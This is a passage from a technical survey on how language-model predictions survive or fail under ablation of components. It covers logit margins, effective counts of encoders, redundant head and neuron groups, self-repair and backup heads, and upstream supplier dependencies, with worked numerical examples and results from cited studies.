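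The average drop in the difference is an imperfect guide to the drop in accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the five year-reading heads reduced the average difference by 2.33 and accuracy by 4.6 points. Removing eight heads that attend to the previous token reduced the average difference slightly less, by 2.21, but reduced accuracy more, by 6.0 points. The prediction on a prompt flips when the loss exceeds that prompt's margin, and two removals with similar average effects may distribute the losses differently across prompts.

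Xu saw the same pattern in a task with a single correct answer. The model had to name the recipient in a sentence where two people went somewhere and one gave the other an object. In OLMoE, removing five heads that attend to the giver's name cut the recipient's average lead over the giver from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy barely changed. In Pythia, removing two groups of late-layer heads together reduced the average lead from 4.00 to -0.47. The model still answered 37.6 percent of the prompts correctly, down from 90.4 percent, even though the average lead was negative.

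### Small disturbances and training for larger margins

If the margin determines how much support a prediction can lose, then small disturbances should mostly affect predictions with small margins. Two studies tested this without removing any components. Their results are still relevant to ablation, because zeroing a component's output $w_u$ is the same as adding $-w_u$ to the stream. Any vector added to the final stream changes the margin according to its component along the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors.

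Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, added vectors to the stream at a late layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model was playing all five members of a committee that discussed health policy, and it always chose its most probable token. It reproduced its original text exactly when they added nothing. In each trial, they disturbed the stream at one token and compared the next ten tokens with the original. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials at low-margin tokens and in none of 2,560 trials at high-margin tokens, even though the largest vectors were as long as the state they were added to.

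The vector's direction mattered as well as the margin. In a further test, vectors that pointed towards a smaller margin changed the text in 43 percent of trials, while vectors of the same size that pointed the opposite way changed it in 2.5 percent. This matches the role of $g_u$ in the inequality, where a component with a large output may contribute little to the margin.

The main comparison used only ten low-margin tokens and five high-margin ones, each disturbed hundreds of times, so the large number of trials makes the evidence look broader than it is. A text change within ten tokens may also begin after the disturbed token. The result still held in a smaller Qwen model and in other policy scenarios, where the text changed in 542 of 3,640 low-margin trials and 3 of 1,820 high-margin trials.

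*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) studied a much weaker disturbance. A model that processes several prompts at once adds numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding errors occasionally change its choice of token. In one test of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, this happened in 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were steps where the margin was below 0.05, which made up only 4.3 percent of the total.

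They then tried to train the problem away. To the usual training objective they added a penalty,

$$\lambda \max(0,\; T - m) ,$$

where $m$ is the margin between the model's own two leading tokens, $T$ is a target and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A prediction that already leads by $T$ incurs no penalty. They set $T$ to 1.5 logits, twice the size of all but the largest 0.1 percent of the rounding disturbances. On a set of school mathematics problems, the number of changed tokens fell from 197 to 128, or by 35 percent, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The share of answers that diverged at any point fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. The model also became worse at the task, solving 33.1 percent of the problems instead of 35.9 percent. Lower targets cost less accuracy, down to 1.3 points, but prevented fewer changes.

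The training made vulnerable steps rarer but did not make the remaining ones safer. Changes still occurred at a median margin of 0.125, because the penalty discourages small margins without ruling them out. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems. The 5th percentile of margins rose from 0.375 to 0.5, while the 95th percentile fell from 13.9 to 12.0.

That trade makes sense as a defense against rounding errors, which can change only the closest decisions. It is less promising against ablation. In Oskin's baseline, removing a single component that supplied more than 15 percent of a token's support lowered that token's score by more than two logits, which is more than the lead the penalty was designed to secure.

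## Many weak contributors: dispensable one by one, needed together

If fifty components share a token's support equally, each supplies 2 percent of it, and losing one does little damage. Real contributions are much less equal, so counting the components that encode the token overstates the weak ones by giving a negligible component the same weight as a decisive one. Removing components one at a time can lead to the opposite mistake, because every weak component can look dispensable even when the prediction needs their combined support.

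### One strong encoder and forty-nine weak ones

Suppose fifty components favour the predicted token over its rival. One adds 3.0 to the margin and the other 49 add 0.02 each, for a total support of 3.98. The table shows the margin left after various removals, for two values of the opposing mass, assuming the remaining components don't change.

| Removed | Margin with opposing mass 2 | Margin with opposing mass 3.5 |
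|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| One weak encoder | 1.96 | 0.46 |
| All 49 weak encoders | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| The strong encoder | −1.02 | −2.52 |

With an opposing mass of 2, the prediction depends only on the strong encoder. The prediction survives the loss of all 49 weak encoders but flips if the strong one is removed, even with the weak ones intact. Counting all fifty encoders therefore overstates the spare capacity.

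A better summary is the effective number of encoders,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_u g_u\right)^2}{\sum_u g_u^2} ,$$

where $g_u$ is the contribution of encoder $u$ to the margin. If $k$ encoders contribute equally, the formula gives $k$, so fifty equal encoders have an effective number of 50. In the example, it gives 3.98² / 9.02, or about 1.8. Ecologists use the same formula to count species without letting rare ones inflate the total.

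The largest encoder's share of the support must lie between $1/n_{\text{eff}}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. In the example, these limits are about 57 and 75 percent, and the true share is just over 75 percent, very close to the upper limit. The sums used to calculate $n_{\text{eff}}$ must include only components that support the predicted token. Contributions of 10 and −9, for example, would give an effective number of 0.006 components.

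The formula accounts for unequal contributions but not for a thin margin. The fifty equal encoders in the previous section have an effective number of 50 whether the opposing mass is 9 or 9.7, but it takes six losses to flip the prediction in the first case and only two in the second. In the table above, the effective number is 1.8 in both columns, but when the opposing mass is 3.5, the weak encoders are no longer dispensable as a group, and losing any 25 of them flips the prediction.

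### Groups that single removals miss

Removing the weak encoders one at a time would not reveal this. Each removal takes away a contribution of 0.02, and the prediction stays the same in all 49 tests. This shows only that each contribution is smaller than the margin. The tests don't measure what the encoders contribute as a group, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude from them that none of the weak encoders matters.

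Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, found groups of this kind in models that answer questions about images. They showed the models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. To answer "red", a model has to rely on its training and ignore the colour shown. They analysed only the pictures for which a model answered this question correctly and could also name the colour shown. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, that left 212 of 467 pictures.

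To find the attention heads responsible for the remembered answer, they ran each model on both questions, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. They then zeroed the selected heads at the last position of the prompt, first one at a time and then all together.

In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing all 21 selected heads changed the answer from the remembered colour to the pictured one for 68.4 percent of the pictures, or about 145 of them. For 85.5 percent of those 145, zeroing the heads one at a time never changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, a smaller model from another family with eight selected heads, the same was true for only 35.3 percent of the answers that changed when all eight were zeroed. One head in layer 15 accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect.

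| Model | Selected heads | Answers changed by removing all | Answers changed by removing the leading head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

The number of selected heads does not predict how much the leading head matters. LLaVA-NeXT has the most, yet its leading head changes nearly three times as many answers as Qwen-VL 7B's.

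Removing the heads as a group caused fairly specific damage. When the question was about the colour in the picture, removing the same heads changed at most 7.5 percent of the answers in any model. This makes it unlikely that the models were failing simply because they had lost too many heads.

Addition is enough to explain why some answers in Lietzow and colleagues' experiments survive the removal of any one head but not the removal of all of them. Suppose the remembered colour leads by 3 logits and each of 21 heads adds 0.2 logits to that lead. The answer then survives the loss of any one head, but removing all 21 takes away 4.2 logits and changes it. Lietzow and colleagues call the answers that survive every single-head removal "fully compensated", which suggests that the remaining heads make up for the missing one. Some compensation may have taken place, but it was at best partial, because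 removing one head still reduced the lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

Counting only the heads that write the answer would have missed most of the heads in these groups. In each model, a few late heads had the pictured colour among the top twenty tokens they wrote to the stream in over 80 percent of cases. For most of the other selected heads, the colour almost never ranked that high. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these other heads direct the flow of information and that later heads write the answer.

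In GPT-2 small, removing a group of 30 attention heads did more damage than removing only the five induction heads in it. Those five are all of the model's induction heads, which copy text that appeared earlier in the prompt. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, divided the model's heads into groups using only its weights, putting heads together if the directions that one writes to tend to match the directions that another reads from.

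To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128, and recorded how much better it predicted the second block than the first. Freezing the five induction heads at their average outputs removed 60.8 percent of this advantage. Freezing the whole group removed 94.7 percent, while freezing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 percent.

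Wang describes the other 25 heads as "individually near-inert" and calls them redundant machinery. Removing random sets of thirty heads did not have the same effect, so the choice of heads matters. But the figures do not show what the 25 contribute. They could be spare copies of the induction heads, each could add a little to the same result, or some could prepare information that the induction heads need.

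### Copies or a distributed code

A group whose members are individually dispensable can be organized in at least two ways. Its members may repeat the same few computations, or each may compute something different that supplies a small part of the result. Removing one member can have the same effect in both cases. In his work on legible transformers, Oskin used a test that distinguishes the two cases.

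The model has 125 million parameters and an unusual type of feed-forward unit, called an intersection unit. Each one multiplies the outputs of two detectors, which range from 0 to 1, so it is strongly active only when both detectors are. Zeroing any one intersection unit typically barely changed the model's loss, but zeroing all of them in every layer raised it by 0.65 nats. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so this increase cuts that probability roughly in half.

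At token position $t$, the intersection units in one layer together add the vector

$$y(t) = \sum_u a_u(t)\, c_u$$

to the stream, where $a_u(t)$ is the activation of unit $u$ and $c_u$ is its write column. If 180 units are copies of one another, they have the same activation $a(t)$ at every position, and the sum becomes $a(t)$ times the fixed vector $\sum_u c_u$. The 180 units can then only add more or less of one vector, even if their individual write columns all differ. Four groups of copies can produce only combinations of four vectors. Units with different activation patterns can produce many more combinations.

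Oskin removed a layer's intersection units and then added back a rank-$r$ approximation of $y(t)$, built from only $r$ fixed vectors. If a small $r$ restores most of the lost performance, the units were doing only a few distinct things. If performance returns only when $r$ is large, the computation was spread over many directions.

In layer 0, the first layer, a rank of 4 restored 95 percent of the effect. There were roughly 180 units for each distinct operation, and for each operation, at least one unit's activation correlated with it above 0.9. In layers 9 and 10, near the end of the network, the required rank was about 256 out of a possible 768. Each operation there combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit correlated with it at only 0.4 to 0.7.

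How widely an operation is spread across units seems to depend on what it detects. In layer 10, a single unit could identify newlines perfectly on new text. The best single unit for digits did slightly better than the best weighted combination of all the units in the block, and the best single unit for punctuation did slightly worse. The clearest spread-out operation responded to boundaries between clauses and sentences. It used 21 units, and no single unit could replace it.

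In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74 to 90 percent of the variation in the activity of the block's units, but restoring that pattern alone in layer 10 recovered only 3.7 percent of the loss. An experimenter who kept only the most active pattern and discarded the rest as noise would have removed nearly everything the later layers used. Low activity is therefore not a reliable sign that a component is dispensable, alone or as part of a group.

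A low rank shows that units repeat one another, but not that any of them can be removed safely. A prediction survives the removal of some units only if the remaining ones still support it enough.

The experiment measured average loss rather than flipped predictions, and it used one training run of a model built from unusual units. The change with depth may not hold in an ordinary transformer.

### Every subset of six neurons

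If a group of neurons is small enough, an experimenter can test every combination of removals. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for six neurons in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons lie in six different layers and, after the article "an", promote words that begin with a vowel. For example, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but with all six neurons removed it preferred "crucial", which cannot follow "an".

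They found the group by recording which neurons had the most influence on the model's predictions across ten million prompts, then looking for neurons that often appeared together. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons usually changed the prediction substantially, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

For the subset test, they used 100 prompts and removed every feed-forward neuron in the six layers except the group and four neurons that are influential on most text. They tried all 64 combinations of the group's six neurons and measured the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token probabilities and the new ones. It is zero if the probabilities are unchanged, and it grows as the damaged model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the original model.

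| Neurons still present | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but removing it from the full group does almost no damage. Shilov and colleagues call a group necessary only if the KL divergence is at least 0.7. None of the six neurons comes close to that threshold alone, and the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together fall just short of it.

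Even within this group of six, the number of surviving neurons is a poor guide to how well the prediction is preserved. The layer 5 and layer 12 neurons together preserve it better than the four neurons left when those in layers 5 and 14 are removed. Those four do about as well as the layer 14 neuron alone.

In this arrangement, which Shilov and colleagues call "redundant voting", the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. They also found a group of seven neurons that is not organized this way. It helps the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the filename Delta.exe. Removing one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

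These results come from 100 favourable prompts, on which the group had already passed tests for being both necessary and sufficient. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed such tests for at least one layer on only 10.3 percent of new prompts. The KL divergence can also rise without a flip, because it measures a change in probabilities.

Trying every combination soon becomes impossible. Six neurons have 64 subsets, but the 53 components in the median carrying set of Oskin's baseline have about nine quadrillion. One alternative is to remove a direction from the stream, which removes what many components write along it without having to identify them. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, tried this on a first-layer unit that separates punctuation and common function words from content words. Zeroing the unit's output changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing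 the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction.

Oskin concludes that experimenters should ablate directions rather than units if a network is redundant. This avoids testing weak carriers one at a time, but the result is harder to interpret. Removing a direction deletes everything the layer writes along it, including information that may be unrelated to the distinction being studied. Comparing the effect with that of removing a random direction also shows only its relative size. If removing a random direction has almost no effect, an effect 148 times as large may still be small.

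### When the damages do not add up

Removing any one neuron from the six-neuron group raised the KL divergence by about 0.01 or less, while removing all six raised it by 4.5. Researchers often use a gap between the joint damage and the sum of the single damages as evidence about how components work together. Backups and chains produce gaps in opposite directions, so the direction matters.

Suppose components A and B together supply 4 logits of a prediction's margin. They might do so in three ways.

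| Arrangement | Lost without A | Lost without B | Sum of single losses | Lost without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: each supplies 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Backups: either can supply all 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Chain: B passes on what A supplies | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If A and B are backups, the prediction is robust to losing either one, and ablating both does more damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. If they form a chain, ablating both does less damage than that sum, because ablating either one already breaks the chain and ablating the other adds nothing.

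The table measures damage in logits of margin. With other measures, such as loss, the effects of removing independent components can seem not to add up. Suppose A and B independently contribute 4 each to a margin of 6, and there is only one rival. Removing either leaves a margin of 2 and raises the loss by 0.12 nats. Removing both leaves a margin of −2 and raises the loss by 2.12 nats, more than eight times the sum of the single increases. This happens even though neither component is a backup for the other, because the loss stays close to zero while the margin is large and rises steeply once the margin is small or negative.

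Measuring damage by probability can also mislead in the other direction. If A and B each contribute 6 to a margin of 1, removing either cuts the probability of the predicted token from 73 percent to less than 1 percent. Removing both cannot reduce it much further, so the joint damage is about half the sum of the individual damages, and two independent components could be mistaken for a chain if only probability is measured.

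The same caution applies to the "an" neurons. Their contributions could simply add up to more than the prediction needs, and the KL divergence would still stay almost flat at first and then rise sharply as more neurons are ablated. The subset test shows which combinations preserve the prediction, but it does not show that any neuron changes its output to replace another.

Some papers use "redundancy" when removing components together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, and others use it when the joint damage is less than that sum. Oskin's paper on fuzzy logic uses it in the first sense. In his model, a quarter of each feed-forward layer's capacity goes to units that compute either "A and B" or "A and not B". Removing these units from one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to about 3.5 nats. Removing them from all twelve layers at once raised it by 5.16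 nats, and he concludes that the units form a distributed, redundant pathway.

Removing the units in layer 0 alone did 2.23 nats of damage. Removing those in the other eleven layers, one layer at a time, did about 1.3 nats of damage in total. But once the units in layer 0 were gone, removing those in the other eleven layers together added 2.9 nats.

Backups would produce this pattern, but Oskin measured it in loss, where independent contributions can produce it too. Large joint effects are also not unique to these units. In a control experiment, removing an equally large random set of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 1.11 nats early in training and 4.63 nats by the end. Oskin attributes most of the growth in both figures to co-adaptation, in which the parts of a network come to depend on one another during training, and greater dependence is hardly evidence of spare capacity.

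In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) uses "redundancy" to mean a shortfall. The paper studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov broke the model's internal state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. He then removed groups of features at layer 5 and measured the effect on features at layer 17 in 200 cells.

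Removing two features from the same biological pathway had a median effect of 0.74 times the sum of their single effects. For groups of three, the median was 0.59 times the sum. Across all groups of three, the joint effect fell short of the sum in 94.1 percent of measurements and exceeded it in only 0.14 percent. Kendiukhov infers that the features carry overlapping copies of the same information, since removing a third feature adds little once two are gone.

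Backups would have produced the opposite pattern. The removed features were all in the same layer, so they could not have fed one another in a chain. But a later component that needs all of them would respond as a chain would, because losing any one of them would switch it off. The shortfall could also come from a limit on how far later features can change. If removing one feature already switches off a later feature, removing another cannot reduce it further.

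Kendiukhov found almost no cases where removing several features together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. He also takes this as evidence that the model has no logical gates requiring several features at once. But in a removal experiment, such a gate would make the joint effect smaller than the sum. He observed this almost everywhere, so his data are compatible with such gates.

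He measured changes inside the network, not in its output, so the ratios don't show whether Geneformer's predictions would survive the loss of a feature. But if three features have equal effects and their joint effect is 0.59 times the sum of their individual effects, removing one has 56 percent of the effect of removing all three. If the features were spare copies of one another, removing one should have had almost no effect.

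## What the remaining components do after a removal

The margin inequality leaves out any change in what the surviving components add. To include it, let $g_v$ be what a surviving component $v$ adds to the margin in the intact network, and $g_v^S$ what it adds once the set $S$ is gone. The sum of the changes is the response,

$$R(S) = \sum_{v \notin S} \left( g_v^S - g_v \right) ,$$

and the margin after the removal, measured with the original divisor, becomes

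$$m_S = m - \sum_{u \in S} g_u + R(S) .$$

After a component is removed, the remaining components' total contribution to a prediction can rise or fall. Suppose a prediction leads by 2. Removing a component that adds 3 would by itself flip the prediction, but if the remaining components then add 1.5 more than before, the prediction still leads by 0.5. Removing a component that adds only 0.5 would by itself leave a lead of 1.5, but if the remaining components then add 2 less than before, the prediction trails by 0.5.

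A count of encoders in the intact network does not account for how the remaining components change after a removal. The count is too low if components that wrote almost nothing before the removal take over afterward, and too high if the encoders all depend on something that the experimenter removes.

### Total effect, direct effect and compensation

The usual terms for these quantities come from causal analysis, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, applied them to language models. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when the rest of the network recomputes. The direct effect is the change there would be if every other component kept its original output. The difference between the two is the compensation, which comes from changes in what later components add:

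$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation} .$$

The compensation in the margin is $R(S)$ when the divisor is held fixed. Most studies instead measure a single token's logit and let the divisor change.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe an attention head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. If a head helps the correct token and the remaining components respond to its ablation by lowering the logit further, they call this "downstream breakage", which they did not study.

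### How much of the loss the network makes up

McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that read from it. They tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that each required a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

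In most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was removed. Researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

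Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text too, when they removed single attention heads from models of several families. On average, the network restored only part of what the head had contributed. For the same head, the amount restored varied between tokens from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

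In 2026, Oskin removed the top 4, 16 and 64 contributors to the predicted token's logit in his baseline model. The logit fell by only 42, 50 and 47 percent of the sum of their direct contributions, respectively. He attributes the shortfall to the remaining components.

The figures describe one token's logit, not its margin over competing tokens, so they don't imply that half of the predictions survive. They also come from only one model. Part of the shortfall may come from the final normalization, which can raise a logit even when the surviving components' outputs don't change.

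### Rescaling can restore a logit but not a prediction

Because a removal usually shrinks the divisor, from $\rho$ to $\rho_S$, some of a lost logit can return. If a token had a logit $\ell$ and the removed component supplied $d$ of it, the new logit is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho_S} \, (\ell - d) ,$$

provided the other components stay the same. Suppose $\ell$ is 15 and $d$ is 0.5, and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is 1.02. The new logit is 14.79, so the token has lost 0.21 instead of 0.5. A change of 2 percent in the divisor has made up more than half the loss, because it applies to the whole logit and not only to the part that the component supplied.

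Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens after zero ablation, and on 91 percent of them after resampling. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, though they consider this figure only a rough guide.

None of this can rescue a prediction that has already lost, because the final rescaling leaves the order of the logits unchanged.

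Each layer also normalizes the stream before reading it, and that rescaling can change what later components add. Any such change is part of $R(S)$.

### Later components that stop pushing the token down

Some self-repair does change the margin. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues call the subtraction erasure. They found that late feed-forward blocks in Chinchilla often lowered the leading token's logit, and lowered it less after an ablation removed some of the token's support. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from this change.

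The early component's direct contribution of 1 overstated its effect on the result, because part of that contribution is cancelled even when nothing is removed. An observer who expected a loss of 1 would see 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the early component's work and the network has no spare copy of anything.

Rushing and Nanda traced this behaviour to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of one head offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct contribution in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. The neurons that compensate vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

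Attention heads can also compensate for a removal. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a token the model is already inclined to predict. In the task of naming the person who receives an object, three other heads, called name movers, produce most of the answer. After the name movers were ablated, the two score-lowering heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. Other heads compensated by a different mechanism.

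### Opposition that was there before the removal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an influence that already exists in the intact network. An ordinary ablation cannot test this because it compares only two states. A component that switches on when a signal disappears can give the same two measurements as one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

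One study asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true, and varied the signal behind their verdicts in steps. It paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement cut the correct verdict's lead over the incorrect one by 53 to 57 percent.

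They then set the neurons to values between the two activations. Let $\lambda$ be 1 at the original activation, 0 halfway to the partner's and −1 at the partner's. If a later component $r$ responds in proportion, its contribution to the verdict is a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda ,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it depends on the signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ contributes more as the signal weakens, which looks like repair. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, its contribution falls and adds to the damage.

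Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at the half steps fairly well. The same removal can therefore make some components compensate and others contribute less, and the sign of the overall response depends on the balance between these effects. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components or tasks, because the components were selected for having weights that favour or oppose words such as "true" and "false", and the experiments covered mainly this one task.

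The steps may also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the paired false statement. Zeroing it on the true statement takes the activation below 1, which reverses the signal instead of removing it. On the false statement, zeroing moves the activation further from 3 and strengthens the signal for "false". The same ablation therefore damages one prediction and helps the other. The effect of resampling similarly depends on the text that supplies the replacement activation.

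### Backup heads

The largest errors in a count come from components that write little until others are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these components in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used the same recipient-naming task, in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads for the three name-mover heads.

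| Measurement | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the correct name | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Combined contribution of the eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |

The backups each contributed about 0.07 on average in the intact model. After the removal, their combined contribution roughly tripled, and the correct name lost only 0.28 of its lead.

To test whether this increase mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. The backups therefore help maintain the lead, but the average lead would have stayed positive without their response. The drop is smaller than the 1.11 increase in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components changed when the backups were frozen.

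Measuring one component at a time in the intact network cannot reliably find such backups. Suppose a backup adds $\max(0,\, 1 - a)$ to a token's logit, where $a$ is a primary component's output and equals 2 in the intact network. The backup adds nothing, a small change in $a$ doesn't affect it, and removing it has no effect, all of which is also true of a component that never does anything. But if an experimenter sets $a$ to 0, the backup adds 1. Gong and colleagues prove that any score based only on a component's activation, its local influence on the output and the effect of removing it alone can give a backup and an irrelevant component the same value.

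One method measures how much damage removing each head does before and after the primary heads are removed, and ranks heads by the increase. It ranked a documented backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. However, it requires knowing the primary heads in advance. It was also much less informative in twelve further tests, where its ranking had an average correlation of 0.12 with how much each head repaired.

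Most of the increase in the backups does not come from rescaling. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization fixed, about 80 percent of the increase remained. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they examined to rescaling.

One possible mechanism is that name movers write a signal that the name has been copied. If they are missing, the cue to copy a name remains in the stream, and a later head acts on it. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in some other texts, so their role is not limited to replacing missing name movers. This account does not cover every head. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that other components do not compensate when induction heads, which copy earlier text, are removed.

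Ahmad and colleagues also tested this task and reject the idea that an ablation recruits dormant heads. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups' response grew as more of the name movers were removed, which is what a graded dependence would produce. A head with a negative slope can still support the answer slightly in the intact model, then support it more as the name movers' signal weakens. On either account, counting the encoders in the intact model would miss most of the support that these heads can provide.

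### Encoders that lose a shared supplier

The response is negative when a removal takes away something that other encoders depend on. Suppose ten copies of a unit each add 0.5 to a prediction's margin and an opposing mass subtracts 2.2, leaving a margin of 2.8. All ten copies read a signal from one upstream unit, which adds nothing to the margin directly.

| Removed | What the copies still add | Margin |
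|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Five copies | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Six copies | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| The upstream unit, if the copies then add nothing | 0 | −2.2 |
| The upstream unit, if the copies keep half their output | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The prediction stays the same if any five copies are removed, but removing the upstream unit can flip it. The upstream unit had no direct contribution, so all the damage comes from the response, which is −5 if the copies become inactive. Adding ten more copies that read the same signal would increase the margin but wouldn't prevent this failure, because all twenty would become inactive together. The replicated first-layer units that Oskin found with his rank test could be vulnerable in this way, since units that are active at the same positions are likely to depend on similar inputs.

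McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on a larger scale. Ablating early layers in Chinchilla had almost no direct effect on the answer but a large total effect, so nearly all the damage came through later layers.

Oskin finds a unit's suppliers by splitting its input the way he splits a logit. A unit multiplies the stream by its read weights, and the stream is a sum of outputs, so each earlier component supplies a definite share of the unit's input. About a dozen of them typically provide ninety percent of the net input. When he removed a unit's eight largest suppliers, its activation fell to 34 percent of its original value, while removing eight random earlier components left it essentially unchanged. If the ten copies in the example fell to 34 percent, they would add 1.7 in total, and the prediction would flip.

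Suppliers also overlap, with many feeding more than one unit. Oskin traced the inputs of the carrying set in his baseline, then the inputs of those suppliers, and so on until he found no new components. The set grew from 53 components to 336 after one step and stopped at 736, or 1.6 percent of the model. Because of the overlap, multiplying the size of the carrying set by the typical number of suppliers per unit overstated the count after one step by a median factor of 3.6 across eighteen models.

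One of Oskin's traced predictions shows how much can depend on an early component. The model continues a text ending "When everything is going well then you just" with "have". Although 42 components carry ninety percent of the net contribution, removing one attention channel in layer 1 changes the prediction. "Have" is not among the 999 tokens that this channel promotes most strongly. In Oskin's trace, the channel feeds a unit in layer 10 that fires on words such as "to" and "could", and that unit feeds one in layer 11 that promotes "have" above every other token.

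The chain may be only part of the explanation. The channel supplies about 2 percent of the layer 10 unit's input, and in the trace it also feeds other components. Ablating it also removes whatever it contributes to "have" directly, so the flip doesn't show how much of the effect passes through any one route. The model gave "have" a probability of only 0.33, so its lead over the nearest rival may have been small.

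### Fan-out and a penalty that reduces it

The fan-out of a component or concept is the number of units that read it. A high fan-out uses a network's capacity efficiently because many units can share one result, but then one loss can affect many units.

In his work on legible transformers, Oskin found that his model built concepts by having a few units feed many others. He then trained a version with a decorrelation penalty, which discourages units from being active at the same time. Units that share inputs tend to be active together, so the penalty also discourages sharing. This model relied more on fan-in, in which each of many independent units combines a wide set of inputs that the others do not use. Oskin reports no loss of quality on ordinary text, but he had not measured how well the model handles unfamiliar combinations of concepts, where shared parts might help.

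It is unclear whether the penalty makes predictions more robust to ablation. Removing one component should affect fewer downstream components. But the penalty also reduced the concept with 562 units to a single unit, so removing one unit could now remove the whole concept. The benefits Oskin reports are easier editing and shorter explanations, and neither measures how many components can be removed before a prediction changes.

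## Several sets can each produce the token, yet losing one changes the answer

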